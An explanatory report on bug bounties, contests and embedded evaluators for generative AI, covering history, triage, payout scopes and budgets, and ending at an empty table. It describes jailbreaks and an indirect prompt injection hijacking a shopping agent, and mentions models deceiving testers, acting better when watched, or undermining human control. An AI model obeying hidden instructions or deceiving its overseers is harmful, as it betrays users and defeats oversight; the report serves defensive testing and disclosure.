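# Bug bounties and prize contests for finding failures in generative AI

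## What a bug bounty is, and what changes when the product is a generative model

A bug bounty programme is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. A software company, or sometimes a government department, publishes a list of the systems outsiders may test and the kinds of flaw it will pay for. It pays for the reports it confirms and fixes the flaws. Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, made the first well-known offer of this kind in 1995, and most big technology companies now run one. Companies began trying bounties on AI systems in 2021 and on generative models in 2023. Generative models produce text, images or actions in response to a written request.

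Applying bug bounties to generative models requires a broader meaning of "flaw". A security bug usually gives someone unauthorized access, but in many failures of a generative model, nobody gains such access and the model just answers a request its developer meant it to refuse. In this report, a flaw is therefore any condition or behaviour that lets an AI system violate a safety, security or other policy meant to govern it. The company or public body that runs a bounty is the operator, and anyone who looks for flaws under it is a participant.

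### Bounties and their relatives

The cheapest way to hear about flaws from outsiders is a vulnerability disclosure programme, a published channel for reporting them with no promise of payment. The US Department of Defense adopted one in 2016, when Secretary Ash Carter signed a policy that told anyone who found a security problem on a Defense website how to report it legally. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre includes a free template for such a policy, which states that the organisation does not pay for reports.

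A bug bounty programme promises money for reports of flaws. OpenAI (2023), for example, opened one for its own products, with rewards that rose with the severity of the flaw. Walshe's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Supporting Data-driven Software Development Life-cycles with Bug Bounty Programmes*, distinguishes bug bounty programmes by their explicit promise of money, since operators of programmes with or without such a promise sometimes send a one-off payment or a T-shirt to somebody who has helped them.

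In a contest, participants try to make AI systems fail within a set period and compete for a fixed prize pool. Twitter ran one in 2021 with $7,000 in prizes. The operator of a contest knows the total prize cost before it starts, whereas the operator of a bounty pays for each additional good report.

A private campaign is a bounty open only to invited or vetted people, usually under a confidentiality agreement and for a limited time. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) took applications from 25 August, began testing on 16 September, and offered $25,000 to the first participant who got the model to answer ten forbidden biology and chemistry questions with a single prompt.

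Red teaming, the broadest of these terms, means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. Staff, contractors or a crowd can do it, so participants in a bounty are red teaming too. Usually, though, red teamers earn a salary or a fee whether or not they find anything. Google has an AI Red Team of this sort, and Google (2023) drew on that team's report when it set out which AI flaws its bounty would cover.

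### How software bounties grew

Netscape announced its "Bugs Bounty" on 10 October 1995, together with a test version of its Navigator 2.0 browser, in a press release preserved in the mailing-list post *Bugs Bounty??* (1995). Jarrett Ridlinghafer, a technical support engineer, came up with the idea, according to Dark Reading's *The Bug Bounty Model*. Netscape offered $1,000 for "severe" security flaws and a choice of some company merchandise for lesser bugs, according to *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks*, an Associated Press story published in The Spokesman-Review at the time. Netscape alone decided which flaws were severe, and bounty operators still have that power, which participants still complain about.

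Few companies followed at first. In the early 2000s, the security firm iDefense began buying reports of flaws in other companies' software. Then Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, offered $500 for critical bugs in its own software, a sum that Decipher's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money* ironically calls "astounding". Mozilla's *Milestone* (2013) dates the first payments to 14 September 2004. According to the security company Duo, the success of these early programmes, and of one run by the security firm TippingPoint, drew in Google, Facebook, Yahoo and eventually Microsoft.

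The commercial platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd started in 2012. A platform lists many companies' programmes in one place, handles payments and, for a fee, sorts the incoming reports. This made bounties practical for organisations that no hacker would otherwise have noticed. It also put a third party with its own interests between companies and hackers. *The platformization of cybersecurity*, a scholarly account from 2025, cites researchers who argue that the platforms turn hackers into gig workers. The largest companies have mostly kept the work in-house. One expert told Dallaway, in *Bug Bounties; Working Towards a Fairer and Safer Marketplace*, that a platform's staff would rarely know these companies' complex software well enough to judge the bugs in it.

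Hack the Pentagon brought bug bounties into government. From 18 April to 12 May 2016, the US Department of Defense let outsiders attack five of its public websites, with HackerOne as host. According to the department's *Hack the Pentagon Fact Sheet* (2016), 1,410 people registered and the first report arrived 13 minutes after the start. The department judged 138 of the 1,189 reports to be valid and unique, and the rest, nearly nine in ten, earned nothing. The US Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* counts only 250 people who submitted reports, so most of those who registered never sent one.

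The pilot cost $150,000, and about half of that went to the hackers. Each valid flaw cost roughly $540 in bounties, or just under $1,100 when the pilot's other expenses are included. The department estimated that an outside firm would have charged more than $1 million for a comparable audit. This comparison is somewhat doubtful because the department was guessing at the price of a contract it never signed. USDS also describes the $150,000 as the contract cost, so the figure probably leaves out the salaries of the people who stood by to make repairs. A better argument for the method is that the department's earlier penetration tests, in which hired specialists attack a system by arrangement, had missed all 138 flaws. The department later ran more bounties, including some on AI.

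### The life of a software report

Suppose a participant tests an online shop and finds a cross-site scripting bug on its search page. This kind of bug lets an attacker write a link to a genuine website that runs the attacker's code in a visitor's browser. It is one of the two kinds most often reported to the NCSC's own reporting service, and the NCSC's toolkit sets out what should happen to the participant's report.

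The participant fills in a form that asks for the page, the type of weakness, what an attacker could do with it, and the exact steps to reproduce it without doing damage. The report gets a reference number and the status "new". Somebody at the shop, or at the platform it uses, then triages the report, which means checking whether it is valid, serious and not already reported, and sending it to those who can fix it. They follow the steps, and if the code runs, the bug is real. If nothing happens, they ask the participant for more detail.

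Then they look for an earlier report of the same bug. Typically only the first person to report a bug gets paid, so a participant who spends a week on it and reports it second earns nothing. Researchers told Dallaway that this rule creates distrust, because outsiders cannot see the company's list of known bugs and so cannot tell whether a report is really a duplicate or the company is making an excuse not to pay.

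A report that passes review gets a severity rating. Many operators use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which scores a bug from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much damage would follow. HackerOne's bands are low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) and critical (9.0 and up). Payouts generally rise with severity. Among 3,000 HackerOne reports that Walshe collected in 2018 and 2019, critical bugs made up 8.5% and earned $7,924 on average, while low-severity ones made up 28.8% and earned $225.

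The report now goes to whoever owns the search page. The programmers change a few lines so that the page treats whatever a visitor types as text to display and never as code to run. The operator may invite the participant to retry the attack and confirm that it fails. It also pays the participant at this point, unless it already did so when triage confirmed the bug. Disclosure comes last. Organisations that use the NCSC's template welcome requests to publish once they have resolved the problem, although many companies would prefer that nothing be published. They also promise a first reply within five working days and aim to finish triage within ten.

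### What a generative model changes

A bakery might put a chatbot on its website to talk about bread but want to keep its recipes secret. It therefore adds safeguards, which are measures meant to stop harmful use or behaviour. It trains the model to refuse requests for recipes, and it filters out any answer that looks like one. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should block, such as a wording that gets the chatbot to recite the rye bread recipe. If the same wording also works for the bakery's other recipes, it is a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of forbidden questions.

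Indirect prompt injection uses instructions hidden in content an AI agent reads, such as a web page, to turn the agent against its user. The victim in this case is the user, who has done nothing wrong. For example, a user might ask an agent, a model that can browse and buy things on her behalf, to compare some flower shops. One shop has hidden an instruction in its web page for visiting agents to order tulips, and the agent buys them without her asking.

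The first step of triage is harder for these failures than for the search-page bug, because a model's outputs vary from run to run. Most generative models choose each next word partly by chance, so the steps that produced the rye recipe once may produce a refusal the next time. Ordinary software has intermittent bugs too, but in generative models intermittent failures are the normal case. If an attack works half the time, a triager who makes five independent tries will miss it about 3% of the time. If it works once in twenty tries, five attempts will miss it 77% of the time, but an attacker can keep repeating it until it works. Operators therefore need a reproducibility threshold, the share of repeated tries in which a reported failure must recur to earn payment. OpenAI set its threshold for attacks on agents at about half in 2026, as Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty to Catch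 AI Abuse* reported.

A failure may also break a policy without breaching any system. The customer with the rye recipe used only his own account and servers he was allowed to use. A triager could check whether the attacker's code had run on the search page, but with the chatbot she has to decide whether the answer broke the bakery's rules, which requires written rules precise enough to settle the matter. For example, they need to specify whether a list of ingredients without quantities counts as a recipe, because somebody will submit one and expect payment.

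The usual severity score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, helps little in judging how bad a generative model's failure is. It measures damage to a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a chatbot that writes an insulting limerick or gives dangerous advice damages none of these. How bad each answer is depends on who might use it, for what, and whether they could have got it elsewhere. Google (2023) refused to pay for harmful answers already available online, and OpenAI's later rules, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program*, exclude jailbreaks that yield only rude language or facts that a search engine would turn up.

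Repair is harder still, because there is often no single line of code to patch. The chatbot's behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical settings that training adjusted together, and no programmer can identify a single one that made it give away the rye loaf. The bakery can retrain the model or tighten the filter, but either change may leave a reworded version of the attack working, or make the chatbot refuse innocent questions about flour. The remedy for cross-site scripting was to keep a visitor's text separate from the site's code. A language model receives its instructions and the web page it is reading as one stream of text, so that remedy has no clean equivalent for prompt injection. Duplicate reports are also harder to identify. Two reports about the search page are duplicates if one code change fixes both, but often nobody can tell whether two differently worded jailbreaks exploit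 the same weakness.

Finally, a flaw found in one model may also work on models from other developers, which have often learned from similar data by similar methods. Such a flaw is called transferable. Ordinary software has a similar problem when thousands of products contain the same free component, but the component's maintainers can issue one repair for everybody to install. With a transferable jailbreak, each developer has to find its own fix, and a report to one company leaves the others exposed unless somebody shares it with them.

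These points apply to some failures more than others. The tulip order looks much like a conventional security bug, because it has a victim, an intruder and an unauthorised purchase. The recipe hardly looks like one. The first companies to run AI bounties noticed the same difference, and it shaped what they were willing to pay for.

### The first AI bounties, 2021 to 2023

Operators that still run bounties have since changed the rules described here. The first public attempt covered Twitter's image-cropping algorithm rather than a generative model. The algorithm predicted which part of a picture people would look at first and cropped the picture to fit. In October 2020 users complained that it treated some groups of people worse than others, and the company's own tests confirmed this. Twitter (2021) then shared the model and its cropping code and invited anyone with a HackerOne account to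 look for further harms between 30 July and 6 August 2021. It kept the contest separate from its security bounty, where staff would close any bias report as not applicable.

Four judges divided the $7,000 among five prizes, the largest of which was $3,500. 9to5Mac reported that one winning entry showed that the algorithm preferred Latin script to Arabic, and another that it favoured emoji with lighter skin. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team behind the contest, told Tech Brew in *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) that the scoring rubric had been the hardest part, because researchers had published plenty on types of harm but very little that put a value on each. The contest came late as a way to get the problem fixed, since Twitter had begun showing ordinary photos uncropped in May, before the first entry arrived, according to its *Sharing Learnings From the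 First Algorithmic Bias Bounty Challenge* (2021).

OpenAI opened its bug bounty on Bugcrowd on 11 April 2023, offering $200 to $20,000 for conventional security flaws. It excluded problems with the content of the model's answers, explaining that safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and directed people who found jailbreaks to a separate form, with no reward. It also barred participants from publishing what they found. Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security firm Luta Security, said in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* that the best researchers refuse to sign such agreements without guaranteed pay.

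Google followed on 26 October 2023, a few months after it and other AI companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House. In *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*, Google vice presidents Richardson and Hansen (2023) wrote that generative AI raised concerns that traditional digital security did not, including unfair bias and made-up facts. The company's scope table was narrower. Google would pay for a hidden prompt injection that changed something in a victim's account, for the extraction of sensitive training data, and for the theft of a confidential model's exact architecture or weights. It would not pay for jailbreaks in the user's own session or for factual errors, which had their own reporting channel. Crouse (2023), in *Google Offers Bug Bounties for Generative AI Security Vulnerabilities*, reported a top reward of $31,337 and listed Microsoft and OpenAI among the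 companies already paying for AI bugs.

In 2023, OpenAI's bug bounty excluded jailbreaks. OpenAI later offered rewards for them, but in private campaigns like the one for GPT-5. The public bounty for safety problems that it added in 2026 covers harmful actions by agents but still excludes jailbreaks.

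## Deciding whether to run a bounty, and of what kind

A company about to release a generative model can look for its failures by having its own staff test it, hiring specialists, letting outside evaluators work in its offices, or offering a bounty, which pays outsiders for the failures they find. A bounty on a popular model will almost certainly find some, but it is harder to know whether it will find failures that the other methods miss and whether anyone will have time to fix them.

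### The case for paying strangers

Outsiders try things that staff do not think of. Patrick Levermore's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, *AI Safety Bounties*, supports this with evidence from ordinary software. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner studied browser bounties in 2013 and counted 31 awards that Google's Chrome team had made for bugs it considered clever or novel. One contest entry led the team to review a whole component of the browser, where it found several more flaws. The three researchers called this evidence anecdotal. The finding plausibly carries over to generative models, where an attack often consists of plain language and the person who finds it may never have written a program.

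Outsiders also have less reason to go easy on a model than salaried red teamers, who may be testing a colleague's work. Adam Gleave, who heads the research organisation FAR.AI, told Rethink Priorities that avoiding this incentive was one of the largest benefits of bounties. But the incentive returns if the operator's own staff decide which reports count as failures.

Paying for results can also make bounties look very cheap. OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest of 2022 drew 1,500 entries for twenty prizes of $500 in credits, or about $7 an entry. But someone had to read every entry, and one researcher told Rethink Priorities that none of them gave OpenAI's researchers a valuable update, mainly because of mistakes in how the company had set up the contest.

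A more practical argument is that people find jailbreaks whether or not anyone pays them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. This supports a reporting channel more than a bounty, since the channel could work without payments. An operator without one should probably open it first, because it costs less than a bounty and gives some idea of how many reports to expect.

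### The case against

Somebody has to check every report, and a public bounty attracts many wrong ones. The people who can tell a real jailbreak from a harmless answer are often the same people who fix jailbreaks, so a bounty can slow repairs while adding to the list of failures to fix. This is reason enough for a small company with a backlog of known failures to wait before offering one.

A bounty may also spread attack methods. Participants who find a way past a safeguard keep that knowledge, whatever they have signed, and the company may need months to close the gap. Alex Rice, then chief technology officer of HackerOne, told Rethink Priorities that well-resourced people with bad intentions would find dangerous attacks anyway, so a bounty mostly improves the chance that well-intentioned people find them first. Rice's company sells bounties, but his argument is a good one for easy attacks.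 It is weaker for attacks that take a skilled team weeks to find, because without the bounty perhaps nobody would have spent that long looking. Hjalmar Wijk, who worked at the evaluation group ARC Evals (now METR), was more worried that participants would share techniques for others to use.

Too much secrecy is also a problem. Before there were bounties, people posted their jailbreaks on social media, where journalists and legislators saw them. An operator that pays on condition of silence keeps some of these examples out of public view. When Rethink Priorities finished its study, OpenAI had not published the entries from its feedback contest, some of which might have appeared online if there had been no contest.

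Finally, a bounty that draws no serious reports can reassure people without good reason. The model may be robust, or the reward may have been too small to interest anyone capable of breaking it. The operator can announce that hundreds of people attacked its model and failed, even though it cannot easily tell which explanation is right.

### An early estimate of the cost

Levermore concluded that AI safety bounties were worth trying, at a cost of $50,000 to $500,000 per trial programme, plus one to six months of staff time. He expected them to work less well than software bounties, because companies can rarely patch a model's failure quickly. He was also unsure whether they would still do more good than harm as models grew more capable.

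Rethink Priorities costed three designs. The cheapest was a contest that an AI company would run itself, with a panel of judges, $50,000 in prizes and a month and a half of work. A private campaign would bring about twenty vetted people into a company for a week to attack unreleased models. It would cost $260,000, with $200,000 for prizes and $60,000 for travel, lodging and other expenses. In Levermore's preferred design, an independent organisation or a government would define dangerous capabilities in advance and pay anyone who got a model to demonstrate one. He budgeted $500,000 for prizes and would offer single prizes of up to $1 million, which he did not expect anybody to win.

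These figures are guesses, and some of the arithmetic is loose. The separate entries for staff time in the private campaign add up to six months, but the total given is four. Levermore checked the estimates against Hack the Pentagon, but took its cost as $75,000, only about half of what the pilot cost. More importantly for anyone planning a programme, none of the three budgets includes the cost of fixing the failures found.

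Levermore thought a trial on 2023 models was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, partly because the organisers could stop it at the first bad sign. He worried more about programmes that ran for years on stronger models. Participants with special access might leak details of a model's training, or the testing itself might do damage. For example, someone trying to prove that a model can run an email scam might send the emails to real people, whereas a professional evaluator would use a sealed test environment. He therefore recommended reviewing each year whether public testing was still safe, and ending it if it was not. He also wanted operators to publish reports by default and publicly explain any decision to withhold one.

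Operators have since tried parts of what Levermore proposed. OpenAI's campaign for GPT-5 used selected applicants and offered a $25,000 reward, below his suggested ceiling of $100,000, but it covered one narrow task, whereas he had imagined a broad range of failures. OpenAI's public safety bounty of 2026 is a continuing, company-run programme, as he had proposed, but it excludes the jailbreaks he wanted such programmes to collect. The Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, in which the security company Gray Swan invited the public to attack AI agents, comes closest to his proposal for an independent organiser.

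He had also hoped that trusted participants might get to see a model's internal activity or retrain it, and doubted that companies would agree. Companies began granting that sort of access in 2026, but they gave it to professional evaluators.

### What to have in place first

In September 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published advice for would-be bounty operators. Their post, *From bugs to bypasses*, adapts the rules for reporting software flaws to "safeguard bypasses", which include jailbreaks. Rowe writes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the advice draws on the institute's experience of judging the Gray Swan challenge.

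A developer needs sound security management before it runs a bounty. A developer that loses reports about its website will also lose reports about its model. If it loses a jailbreak report, an outsider has a working attack and nobody is fixing the flaw.

The developer should then review the model internally and deal with the weaknesses its own staff find before inviting outsiders. Otherwise it will pay outsiders for discoveries an employee could have made quickly, and its staff will spend time triaging every duplicate report.

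The published scope should be clear enough for participants to know what counts as success. Reports should also be easy to track and reproduce. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* mentions unique reference numbers and tools for copying and sharing an attack. A generative model may respond differently after a small change of wording, so a triager who retypes an attack from a screenshot may end up testing a different one.

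The two bodies broadly welcomed bounties, but warned that having one does not automatically make a model safer. They expected triage to take considerable effort. Infosecurity Magazine reported that they left some difficult questions open, including how to rate a jailbreak's severity without knowing where a customer will use the model, and how public a programme should be. The principles can help an operator check whether it is ready, but are much less useful for choosing what kind of programme to run.

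### Five kinds of outside testing

The table compares the main options. The entries are rough, since contracts differ a lot.

| Form | Cost to the operator | Depth of access | Independence | Speed | Failures it finds best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing programme | Open-ended; rises with each valid report | Usually the public product | Outsiders search, the operator judges | Reports arrive at any time, mostly after release | Failures in everyday use, and new ones after updates |
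| Open contest | Fixed prizes, unpredictable triage | The public product or a test copy | Higher with outside judges | Weeks or months, then it stops | Many variations on a chosen type of attack |
| Private campaign | Capped rewards, plus vetting | The public product or an unreleased model | Confidentiality terms limit what participants can publish | Weeks, once vetting is over | Difficult attacks in specialist fields such as biology |
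| Contracted red team | A fee, whatever the result | Often early versions of a model | Weaker if the team wants repeat business | Can finish before release | Planned coverage of particular risks |
| Embedded evaluators | Staff time, office space and computing | Internal models, records and staff | The company still controls access and some publication | Weeks to months | Failures in training, internal use and oversight |

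Specialists can test areas that a crowd would neglect, because bounty participants choose work that pays well or that they enjoy. OpenAI has given outside organisations early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments of areas including long-running autonomous work, deception, the planning of laboratory biology and offensive hacking, and let the teams use their own methods.

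Direct comparisons between a crowd and specialists are rare, and the best-known one is unfair to the crowd. One researcher, who found little of value in the ChatGPT Feedback Contest, thought OpenAI's internal red teaming and outside audits had produced more. But according to Rethink Priorities, OpenAI had spent between ten and a hundred times as much staff time on outside testing of GPT-4 as on the contest. A fairer test would give both methods the same budget.

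### Evaluators inside the company

Bounty participants normally see the same finished model that customers do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the worst failures. A model could do harm inside the company before its release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Safety also depends on the people and procedures around a model, such as whether the company monitors every place where staff use it. And a model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than in ordinary use. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems covertly work against their developers, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

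Anthropic came closest to this in October 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like" access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The team's six members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions.

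METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written under an older agreement, relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have blocked that review altogether but redacted nothing. The acceleration assessment's conclusions are better informed, but readers have to take more of them on trust, though METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them.

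OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower agreements, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes as pilots. Each of the four organisations has its own subject:

- Apollo Research has a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what they will examine, including whether training encourages models to undermine human control and whether they have tried to do so during internal use.
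- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work.

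The detailed terms can reduce an assessor's independence. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves which of its staff may take part, decides on requests for more access and can request redactions. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. In return, it can report which requests OpenAI declined, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Apollo Research may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Transluce likewise wrote that its access was not "employee-like".

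Publication may also take a while. In principles for outside assessors issued in September, OpenAI asks for time to fix the problems they find before anyone publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

Few operators could copy these arrangements. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace, so someone else has to pay the salaries. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised commitments of about $71 million for its work as a whole. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model cannot expect a nonprofit to work on site for free, and it has no training run to inspect.

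The choice depends a good deal on which failure the operator fears. Bounty participants could not discover that a training run had rewarded a model for deceiving its testers, because that evidence stays inside the company. But several thousand members of the public will try more odd requests than six in-house evaluators. If the main fear is that a skilled person could extract dangerous biological information, a private campaign with a few biologists makes more sense than a public contest. A contest is a reasonable way to start if the operator mainly fears that websites will hijack a shopping agent.

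### A sample budget

Suppose a medium-sized company plans a three-month contest on such a shopping agent. It expects 1,500 reports, as many as the ChatGPT Feedback Contest received, and expects 12% of them to be valid, as in Hack the Pentagon, for a total of 180 valid reports. The costs below are assumptions for illustration.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes | A fixed pool | $100,000 |
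| Platform | Flat fee for hosting, payments and use of the model | $40,000 |
| Triage | 1,500 reports, 30 minutes each, at $80 an hour | $60,000 |
| Judging | 180 reports, two judges for 30 minutes each, plus 60 hours for rules and disputes, at $150 an hour | $36,000 |
| Repair | 15 separate weaknesses behind the 180 reports, 80 hours each, at $100 an hour | $120,000 |
| **Total** | | **$356,000** |

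Prizes make up 28% of the total cost, although they are the only figure the company is likely to advertise. Repairs cost more, at $120,000. If the company skips them, its agent will still be open to fifteen known hijacks, most of them known to some of the participants.

The triage figure is the least certain. If four times as many reports arrive and the extra ones are all worthless, triage rises to $240,000 and the total to $536,000, with no more flaws found. Triage would also need about six full-time people for the three months instead of one and a half. A fixed prize pool does not limit these costs. The company could limit the number of reports per participant, or reject any report that does not include a recording of the attack working several times.

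The company should also ask what else the money would buy. The contest costs $236,000, excluding repairs, which any method of testing would make necessary. At $150 an hour, that would pay one specialist for about ten months. For a simple agent that deals only with the company's own catalogue, the specialist is probably the better choice. The case for a contest is stronger if the agent reads the open web, because that exposes it to indirect prompt injection, and a few hundred participants will think of more places to hide instructions than one person will.

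## Defining which failures will be paid for

The company with the shopping agent expected 180 of its 1,500 reports to be valid, but that number depends on the bounty's scope, the published list of systems and failures for which the company will or will not pay. If the scope is vague, triagers spend time on reports the company didn't want and then argue with the people who sent them.

### Writing the rules

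An operator first lists the systems that participants may attack. For the shopping agent, these would include the chat window, the programming interface behind it, the software that processes uploaded files, and every service the agent can act on, such as payment. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for the platform's customers, recommends making such a list and holding back non-critical updates while a bounty runs, so that everyone attacks the same system.

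The list should also state who owns the model, because an operator whose agent runs on another company's model may be unable to fix a jailbreak. Microsoft tells participants in its *Copilot Bounty Program* to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI.

Next, it helps to describe each failure as an outcome that must not happen. HackerOne's example is an assistant that should neither read other users' data nor change the current user's account. For the shopping agent, "the agent must not buy anything the user did not ask for" is a good rule because a triager can check it against the order history. "Prompt injection" is a worse rule because it names a method. A participant who hides text on a web page and gets the agent to praise one shop's tulips has injected a prompt, but the operator may not want to pay for that.

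Programs also set rules for testing and proof. Microsoft asks for the conversation ID, which lets its staff find the exact exchange. OpenAI requires participants to attack only their own test accounts, according to ITPro. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close theoretical, AI-written reports.

Exclusions take up a lot of space in the rules. Some cover failures that harm only the attacker, and others cover problems the operator already knows about. Microsoft normally won't pay for a type of flaw if it is already working on a broad fix. Anthropic warns that if its current repair project will fix a reported way around the permission prompts in Claude Code, its programming agent, it will probably close the report as a duplicate. The warning saves people some work, but they still can't check whether a report is really a duplicate.

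Severity levels come last. HackerOne's sample scale depends mostly on whom an attack affects and how far the attacker gets:

- Critical: an attacker plants material that the assistant then shows to every user, or uses the assistant to change somebody else's password.
- High: an attacker makes the assistant change another user's settings.
- Medium: an attacker reaches an internal function that should be off limits, but changes no data.
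- Low: the assistant reveals harmless parts of its hidden instructions.

The examples give both sides something to compare a report with, but they will not prevent every dispute, since the difference between changing a stranger's password and changing a stranger's settings is sometimes small.

For harmful content, HackerOne suggests "flags", which are fixed payments for specified outcomes. Its example is a prompt that gets an image generator to draw blood. Hundreds of prompts might do that, and with a fixed price the operator doesn't have to judge the merit of each.

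### What four large companies pay for

OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March. The program pays for reports of problems that cause real harm but don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. It covers hijacked agents, leaks of users' or OpenAI's own information, and ways to evade account bans or controls on automated use. The covered products include the Atlas browser and the programming agent Codex, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI may also pay for other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix.

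Google announced a separate reward programme for AI in October 2025 (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). Two Google employees admitted that the scope of its AI rewards had not always been clear (TechRadar, *Google launches AI bug bounties*). The programme covers issues in which interaction with a generative model is integral (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*). Its top category is "rogue actions", which are attacks that change a victim's account or data. Theft of sensitive data also ranks high.

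Anthropic's public bounty is the most conventional of the four. Anthropic (2026) closed its unpaid disclosure programme to new reports on 7 May and directed everyone to the bounty, which covers the company's infrastructure and code. Microsoft's Copilot rules also lean towards traditional security. Only two of the fourteen vulnerability types in their reward table, "inference manipulation" and "inferential information disclosure", are specific to AI models.

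| | OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Google AI programme | Anthropic bug bounty | Microsoft Copilot bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of rules | March 2026 | October 2025 | May 2026 | April 2026 |
| Systems | Agents and other OpenAI products | AI features in Google products, ranked by importance | Infrastructure and code, including Claude Code | Copilot on the web, in Edge and Windows, on phones, and on WhatsApp and Telegram |
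| Main failures covered | Hijacked agents, data leaks, evasion of account controls | Rogue actions, data theft, help with phishing, model theft | Security vulnerabilities | Security vulnerabilities of at least moderate severity |
| Indirect prompt injection | Pays if it works at least half the time and causes harm or a leak | Pays if it changes a victim's account or exposes data | General rules do not mention it | Pays only if it affects someone besides the attacker |
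| Jailbreaks and harmful content | Generally excluded; private campaigns cover some | Excluded | Excluded; accepts reports by e-mail | Excluded; accepts reports as "AI derived harm" |
| Proof | Consistent reproduction, test accounts, suggested remedy | Reporter must verify the issue and show a clear risk | Steps to reproduce and a working demonstration | Reproduction on the latest version, with conversation number |

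The companies agree most closely on attacks in which an outsider harms a user. They disagree on some smaller matters, such as leaks of an assistant's hidden instructions. On HackerOne's scale, such a leak can have low or even high severity, depending on what it reveals, but Microsoft normally pays nothing for it.

Google has defended its exclusion of jailbreaks by arguing that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. The first reason is a good one when a chatbot insults a user who asked it to, but a poor one when it gives a user instructions for a weapon, which could harm other people. OpenAI and Anthropic handle jailbreaks of the second kind in private campaigns on biological risks. Someone without an invitation can still report such a jailbreak to Anthropic by e-mail, but the public bounty will not pay for it.

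*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls these scopes too narrow. It proposes that companies pay for almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm, unless the user was plainly at fault, and that they publish examples of accepted and rejected reports. Publishing examples would take little effort and help everyone. The broader scope would be difficult to apply, because the company would have to decide what counts as substantial after a report arrives, when it also has an interest in not paying.

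### How common these rules are

Large model developers are unusual in having AI rules at all. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies with substantial AI products, taken from lists by the market research firm Gartner. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on bounty platforms, in search results and on its own website. They found 168 documents, split the passages on AI into 422 pieces and sorted these by theme. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 pieces and agreed closely, scoring 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

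Ninety-six of the companies, or 36%, had no disclosure channel, not even an e-mail address for security problems. Bug bounties were run by 40%, 16% had a disclosure programme without rewards, and most of the rest offered only a contact address. Just 18% of all the companies mentioned AI flaws. Among model providers, 48% mentioned them and only 8% lacked a channel.

A company whose policy does not mention AI may still accept reports about AI. Only seven companies explicitly refused all AI reports, and one, the bank Nubank, called its exclusion temporary. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had no AI rules but had fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Still, researchers could not have known from Cursor's policy whether they could be paid for looking for AI flaws.

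Piao and colleagues counted how often the policies that mentioned a type of AI failure included or excluded it. Some of the results were:

| Failure | Policies that include it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
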